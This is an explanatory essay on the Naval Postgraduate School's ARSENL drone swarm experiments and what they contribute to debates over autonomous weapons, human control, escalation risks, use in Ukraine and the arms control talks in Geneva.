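Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to instruct it. If instructing each robot took five seconds, an operator with 174 robots would have to leave each one alone for more than 14 minutes. Commands to whole groups reduce the time per robot, as they did for ARSENL's swarm operator.

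The other OFFSET team, whose system was called CCAST, often mixed real and virtual vehicles in the final experiment. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) explains that an operator commanded both kinds in the same way. This let the team enlarge the swarm, or continue when wind grounded aircraft. A mixed swarm can test an operator's workload at full size, but the real aircraft have more room than the total suggests because virtual aircraft do not obstruct them.

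Radio also remained a problem. CCAST vehicles communicated through fixed access points, and Taranta and colleagues note that two neighbouring vehicles could not exchange messages unless both had a connection, which made collisions more likely. Northrop Grumman used a network that let vehicles communicate directly with one another.

ARSENL kept working on swarms that lose messages and aircraft. In *Design and Implementation of a Distributed Ledger to Support Data Survivability*, Pommer (2021) developed a way for aircraft to keep copies of one another's mission data, so that a lost aircraft's records would survive. Pommer tested it in simulation and on the laboratory's aircraft at Camp Roberts. By then, ARSENL was also flying a quadrotor of its own design, the Mosquito Hawk.

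A year later, Dietz (2022) addressed the network's lack of encryption in *Utilizing the Messaging Layer Security Protocol in a Lossy Communications Aerial Swarm*. Earlier researchers had tried running encryption methods approved for classified information on the swarm's small computers, but with fifty members this left little or no processing power for anything else. Dietz tried a newer protocol in which the whole group shares a key and can change it to shut out a captured aircraft. It worked in simulation and in ground tests with real aircraft, but the tests included no mechanism to ensure that messages arrived. An aircraft that misses a key change can no longer read what the others send.

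It is less certain whether ARSENL is still active. The school's website still lists the lab, and the school still runs field experiments at Camp Roberts. *Long-Standing Navy Program Accelerates Drone, AI, and Technology Development Under Field Conditions* (Linehan, 2025) describes one in May 2025 with more than a hundred flights, including work on swarms. But private companies also bring experiments there, according to the school's *Past Events*, so a swarm flown at Camp Roberts may not be ARSENL's. The 2026 simulations by Clark and colleagues came from the school's physics and mechanical engineering departments and their partners in Santa Barbara. The clearest dated evidence of ARSENL's own work is from 2021 and 2022.

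## What did the flights add to the debate over swarms and autonomous weapons?

Writers on military strategy were citing ARSENL's plans months before it flew fifty aircraft. The most prominent was Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons before moving to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His *Unleash the Swarm* (2015) gave two examples of American work on swarming: a group of Navy boats that had practised escorting a ship, and the Naval Postgraduate School's plan for a "50-on-50" dogfight. Later in March, CNAS's *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) mentioned the same plan alongside a Harvard swarm of more than a thousand simple robots.

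In July 2015, P. W. Singer, a strategist at the New America Foundation, told New Hampshire Public Radio for its report on the May trials that a swarm could surround an enemy at sea and overwhelm its defences. Even if the defenders shot down 90% of the drones, he said, the last 10% could still damage or sink a ship. With fifty drones, that would mean five hits. The Camp Roberts flights did not test this. The aircraft carried no explosives, and the damage from five hits would depend mostly on the warhead.

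After the flight, Scharre told a Senate committee in *Future of Warfare* (2015) that the school was researching "aerial swarm combat". He listed this research with Army, Marine Corps and DARPA projects as hints of a shift from a few expensive platforms to many cheap ones. ARSENL's work was good evidence that parts of the US military took swarms seriously, but much weaker evidence of how a swarm would perform in a war.

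Some of the enthusiasm also came from within the Naval Postgraduate School. According to the school's *Inaugural CRUSER Colloquium Discusses Future Swarm on the Battlefield*, Scharre spoke at a colloquium on campus, where Wayne Hughes, a retired Navy captain who taught at the school, said the technology was "begging to be adopted". John Arquilla, whose theory of swarming Scharre built on, was also a professor there.

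### What Scharre saw at Camp Roberts

Scharre later watched two of the laboratory's swarms fight, ten against ten. *Armata nimănui*, the Romanian edition of his book *Army of None*, gives the fullest outside account of an ARSENL battle. He probably visited before the November 2016 trial, because Duane Davis still spoke of capture the flag as a later goal.

The two swarms, Red and Blue, circled in opposite corners of the arena until Davis counted down and each side's commander pressed a key. The swarms closed the distance within seconds. Every aircraft ran Greedy Shooter, the rule of chasing the nearest opponent. Some of the academies' aircraft also used this rule in 2017. A person could tell the swarm to wait, follow, attack or land, and the aircraft then acted on their own.

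Red led the first round by four hits to two. Then the aircraft began circling one another and neither side could score. Davis explained that identical aircraft with identical software sometimes reach a deadlock. The second round ended 3–3. Red's commander, who had pressed the key, jokingly took credit for winning the third 7–4.

Scharre could not tell from the commander's screen who was winning because the icons overlapped, though Davis could sometimes make out which aircraft were chasing which. The commanders had started the fight, but they only watched for most of it.

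### Were the aircraft autonomous weapons?

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

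In a talk with the same title as his book *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) illustrated the difference with two weapons that attack radars. A pilot who fires an anti-radar missile already knows of a particular radar, and the missile steers itself to it. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for up to two and a half hours, so the person launching it only needs to think that radars are likely to be there.

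The fifty aircraft flown in August 2015 fall outside both categories because they had no weapons and no targets. Their software made decisions about formation, choosing which aircraft to follow.

The mock battles are harder to classify. The aircraft were unarmed, so the definition does not literally apply to them either. But if they had carried guns controlled by the same software, a person would have ordered the attack, and the software would then have picked an opponent, manoeuvred behind it and fired without further human approval. On a plain reading, that would be an autonomous weapon. The safety pilots would not have changed this, because the directive's definition includes weapons that people supervise.

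One could reasonably say that at Camp Roberts the operator selected the opposing swarm as the target and the software only divided up its aircraft, because the software already knew which aircraft were opponents. In a war, the software would have to identify the opponents, so it would do much of the selecting itself.

In April 2017, the academies' aircraft landed on the opponent's flag. This is closer to what a cruise missile does, because a person can choose a fixed place in advance and the machine only has to get there.

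### Do cheap numbers favour the swarm?

Scharre's case for swarms in *The Coming Swarm* (2014) starts with budgets. From 2001 to 2008, the US Navy's and Air Force's budgets, excluding war spending, grew by 22% and 27% after inflation. Yet the number of Navy ships fell by 10% and the number of military aircraft by 20%, because each new ship or aircraft cost so much more than the last. This leaves an enemy with accurate missiles fewer targets to hit. Scharre argued that large numbers of cheap drones would reverse the problem, because the enemy would have to pay for defences against all of them.

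The second part of the case concerns coordination. *Swarming and the future of conflict*, a study Arquilla wrote with David Ronfeldt for the RAND Corporation in 2000, defines swarming as a "deliberately structured, coordinated, strategic way" to strike from all directions. It describes four forms of fighting in history. In a melee, people fight as individuals. In massed formations, they fight in ranks. In manoeuvre warfare, several formations move separately and support one another. In a swarm, many small, dispersed units coordinate closely enough to fight as a whole.

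Arquilla and Ronfeldt had soldiers in mind for swarming, but Scharre argued that robots suit it better because it requires a great deal of communication and a willingness to lose individual members. Robots also have to coordinate if they are to reduce the number of people needed. According to *Armata nimănui*, keeping one Predator drone over an area around the clock took seven to ten pilots and another twenty people to watch its sensors.

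The best reply is to accept the point about numbers and question the one about coordination. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, distinguishes a drone swarm, whose members adjust their behavior in response to one another's messages, from "drones en masse", which people direct or program in advance. An enemy can attack a swarm by jamming those messages or exploiting faults in its software. Drones en masse are simpler to build and have no such messages to jam, although jamming may still cut their link to an operator. Kallenborn expects swarms to cost more as they become more capable, which would reduce their price advantage.

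ARSENL's flights showed that flying large numbers of cheap drones was feasible, but also that a swarm can lose much of its communication even without jamming. Scharre himself writes that a swarm without enough communication will "rapidly devolve into melee combat". Greedy Shooter was in effect a melee, since the aircraft did not coordinate with each other.

Nor do cheap numbers help only the attacker. Scharre, like ARSENL, had defensive swarms in mind as well.

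### Can one person control a swarm?

Arguments against armed swarms on grounds of human control are mostly about swarms in general, but one critic names the school. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, written for a European network of disarmament think tanks, Verbruggen (2019) cites the school's work on "playbooks", collections of ready-made tactics from which an operator can choose.

Verbruggen describes four ways to control a swarm:

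- switching between ready-made behaviours, as with a playbook
- changing the settings of a behaviour, such as how far apart the robots stay
- steering one member so that the others respond to it
- altering the swarm's surroundings, for instance with virtual beacons that attract or repel it

Verbruggen expects playbooks to be the most common method in battle, but objects that they "reflect the intention of the designers, not operators". Verbruggen illustrates this with a borrowed comparison between two American air defence systems. Commanders using the Navy's Aegis write rules for each mission, and someone has to insert a physical key before a missile can be fired. Operators of the Army's Patriot choose from modes that its designers programmed. The commanders Scharre watched were closer to the Patriot operators, because they had four orders to choose from.

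The objection is also that an operator may not be able to predict what an order will do, because a swarm's behaviour results from many small reactions among its members. A swarm takes time to respond, and a second order sent too early can make matters worse. For example, repeatedly telling a half-scattered swarm to regroup can scatter it further. Checking that each robot works correctly does not prove that the group will. The deadlock at Camp Roberts was a mild case of this, in which every aircraft followed its rule and the result was a stalemate that was not written into the rule.

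These worries are strongest for swarms with no central plan. They apply less to the flight of fifty, which people had largely planned in advance. Verbruggen, writing about swarms in general, also warns that not all of the problems affect every design.

Scharre replies that people shouldn't try to control each drone. He told an Army magazine that one person can direct only a single-digit number of separate vehicles, just as a fire team leader can manage three soldiers but not twenty (Roght, 2017, *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*). But someone who gives a task to the whole swarm has only one thing to manage, so Scharre says the swarm's size becomes "basically limitless".

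The experience of ARSENL's swarm operator supports this on workload, but it doesn't show that the operator would have enough control over the use of force. An operator can easily send one order to fifty armed drones but would find it hard to know what each is about to shoot at. The soldiers in Scharre's analogy can recognise a civilian or question an order, but Greedy Shooter did neither.

Kallenborn says a truly massive swarm would probably have to choose its own targets, because people could not do it fast enough. He argues that armed swarms of this kind would count as weapons of mass destruction, since they could kill many people and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. His argument depends on their targeting remaining poor, and it concerns much more dangerous machines than the foam aircraft that played tag over an empty range.

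Arquilla and Ronfeldt themselves took a middle position. They doubted that military swarms should be fully autonomous and wanted someone to keep "topsight", an overall view of the situation (Hälterlein, 2025, *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*). Scharre's account of the blurred screen suggests how difficult that could be even with twenty aircraft, though the display was experimental and a better one might help. UNIDIR (2020), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, called the question of how people should control swarms "a nascent area of research".

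### Could opposing swarms escalate a conflict?

In 2017 the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argued in the journal *Survival* that autonomous weapons could make a crisis more dangerous. Two opposing swarms might monitor each other at close range, each programmed to respond quickly to an attack. If one mistook a movement or malfunction for an attack and fired, the other would fire back, and the fighting could spread before anyone understood how it had begun. Scharre fears something similar, which he calls a "flash war". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared it to flash crashes, in which trading programs have reacted to one another faster than people could intervene.

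Verbruggen adds that even an unarmed swarm can cause trouble, because an adversary who sees it approaching may not be able to tell whether it carries weapons or cameras. If it strays across a border, the other side may take it for an attack. This risk seems more immediate, since it requires only one swarm and a neighbouring state that fears an attack.

But militaries have used fast automatic weapons for decades. Scharre said in a 2018 talk that at least thirty countries had defensive systems that could fire by themselves at incoming missiles or aircraft. People decide when to switch on the automatic mode, and the systems fire only at objects with certain speeds, altitudes and radar signatures. States could put similar limits on swarms, for example by confining them to a particular area and a short period. Such limits reduce the danger but don't remove it. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down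 two allied aircraft in Iraq.

The comparison with defensive systems is also incomplete, because a ship's gun stays with the ship and fires at things that come towards it, while a swarm can go out and meet another swarm. The two sides will not have tested their software against each other. Two hostile militaries also have no outside body to halt both sides, as a stock exchange can halt trading when prices collapse.

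The contestants at Camp Roberts had agreed to fight, the Arbiter kept the score for both sides, and the safety pilots could intervene, so the battles could not test whether a misunderstanding would start a war. They do give some idea of how quickly a fight could unfold. Two Zephyrs flying towards each other at 18 metres a second from opposite sides of the academies' 500-metre arena would meet in about 14 seconds. An operator could press a key in that time but could hardly investigate what the other side intends, and military drones can be much faster.

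### From test ranges to Ukraine

Larger flights soon followed ARSENL's. In 2016 the Pentagon released 103 Perdix micro-drones from fighter jets. Hälterlein quotes the Pentagon's description of the drones as sharing a "distributed brain", which let them rearrange themselves when some dropped out. A few appeared to crash. Later American programmes have aimed for thousands of vehicles, though these are goals rather than completed flights. Hälterlein warns against taking military and company claims at face value.

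Large drone light shows can also be misleading, because the drones generally fly paths that people have programmed in advance. Kallenborn's definition makes them drones en masse rather than a swarm, but he uses the thousand drones that formed moving pictures at the 2018 Winter Olympics as an example of what a swarm can do.

Researchers did not expect swarms in combat soon. Verbruggen wrote in 2019 that operational military swarms were "still a few decades away", and UNIDIR described the technology in 2020 as "rather brittle". In February 2021, after Armenia and Azerbaijan had fought a six-week war in which both used many drones, Verbruggen wrote in *Drone swarms* that swarms had still not arrived. Three months later, according to Hälterlein, Israel used a swarm system called Legion-X against Hamas to search for targets and relay information.

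Ukraine has gone further by using small swarms to attack. The Cipher Brief, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that Ukrainian units have used software from a local company, Swarmer, more than a hundred times against Russian positions, with three to eight drones at a time. The forecast of decades was therefore too cautious, at least for small groups. Still, these swarms are strikingly small, given that ARSENL flew nine aircraft together in February 2015, though not under fire.

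Three to eight drones are too few to settle the argument about human control, because one person can direct about that many individually. Retired Rear Admiral Mike Studeman, a former head of US naval intelligence, told The Cipher Brief that there were "many miles to go" to reach the most sophisticated swarms.

Germany announced in November 2024 that it would send Ukraine 4,000 HX-2 drones from the defence company Helsing. Helsing says that several of them "can assemble into swarms" and that they can find and attack targets without a data link. The size of the order doesn't show how many will fly together or how much they will coordinate.

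Most of the very large drone attacks in the Ukraine war have been what Verbruggen calls "proto-swarms", attacks by many machines that do not coordinate with one another. Russia has sent hundreds of one-way attack drones at Ukraine in a single night, most of them flying to targets people had chosen before launch. These raids support the warning about saturation that motivated ARSENL, Scharre's argument about cost, and Kallenborn's point that an attacker can have the numbers without the difficult software. There is much less evidence so far for the value of coordination, and the combat reports include no fights between swarms, which ARSENL had set out to study.

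### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In December 2016, a month after ARSENL's ten-against-ten trial, Human Rights Watch (2016) urged the treaty's members to set up a formal group of experts and work towards a ban on fully autonomous weapons as a class.

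The members set up the group, and it has since agreed on principles. According to HCSS's *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), the principles call for a certain quality of "human-machine interaction", which is much vaguer than a ban. Many campaigners and some governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Verbruggen reports that Russia and the United States opposed making it the focus of the talks, and that its supporters disagree about what it means.

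In 2023 the treaty's members asked the group to draft the elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. They did not decide whether the agreement would be binding. Even after agreeing on the elements, governments would still have to negotiate the text, and a single country can block a decision because the members act by consensus.

UNIDIR forecast in *The Advent of Robotic Swarms Will Further Complicate Multilateral Negotiations* (2020) that swarms would make talks on autonomous weapons harder, and the mock battles suggest one reason. A rule might require a person to approve every attack, but when a commander at Camp Roberts pressed a key and ten aircraft each went after an opponent, it isn't obvious whether that was one attack or ten. The rule would have to specify how to count, because the commander had approved the action as a whole but no one had approved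 each aircraft's attack individually.
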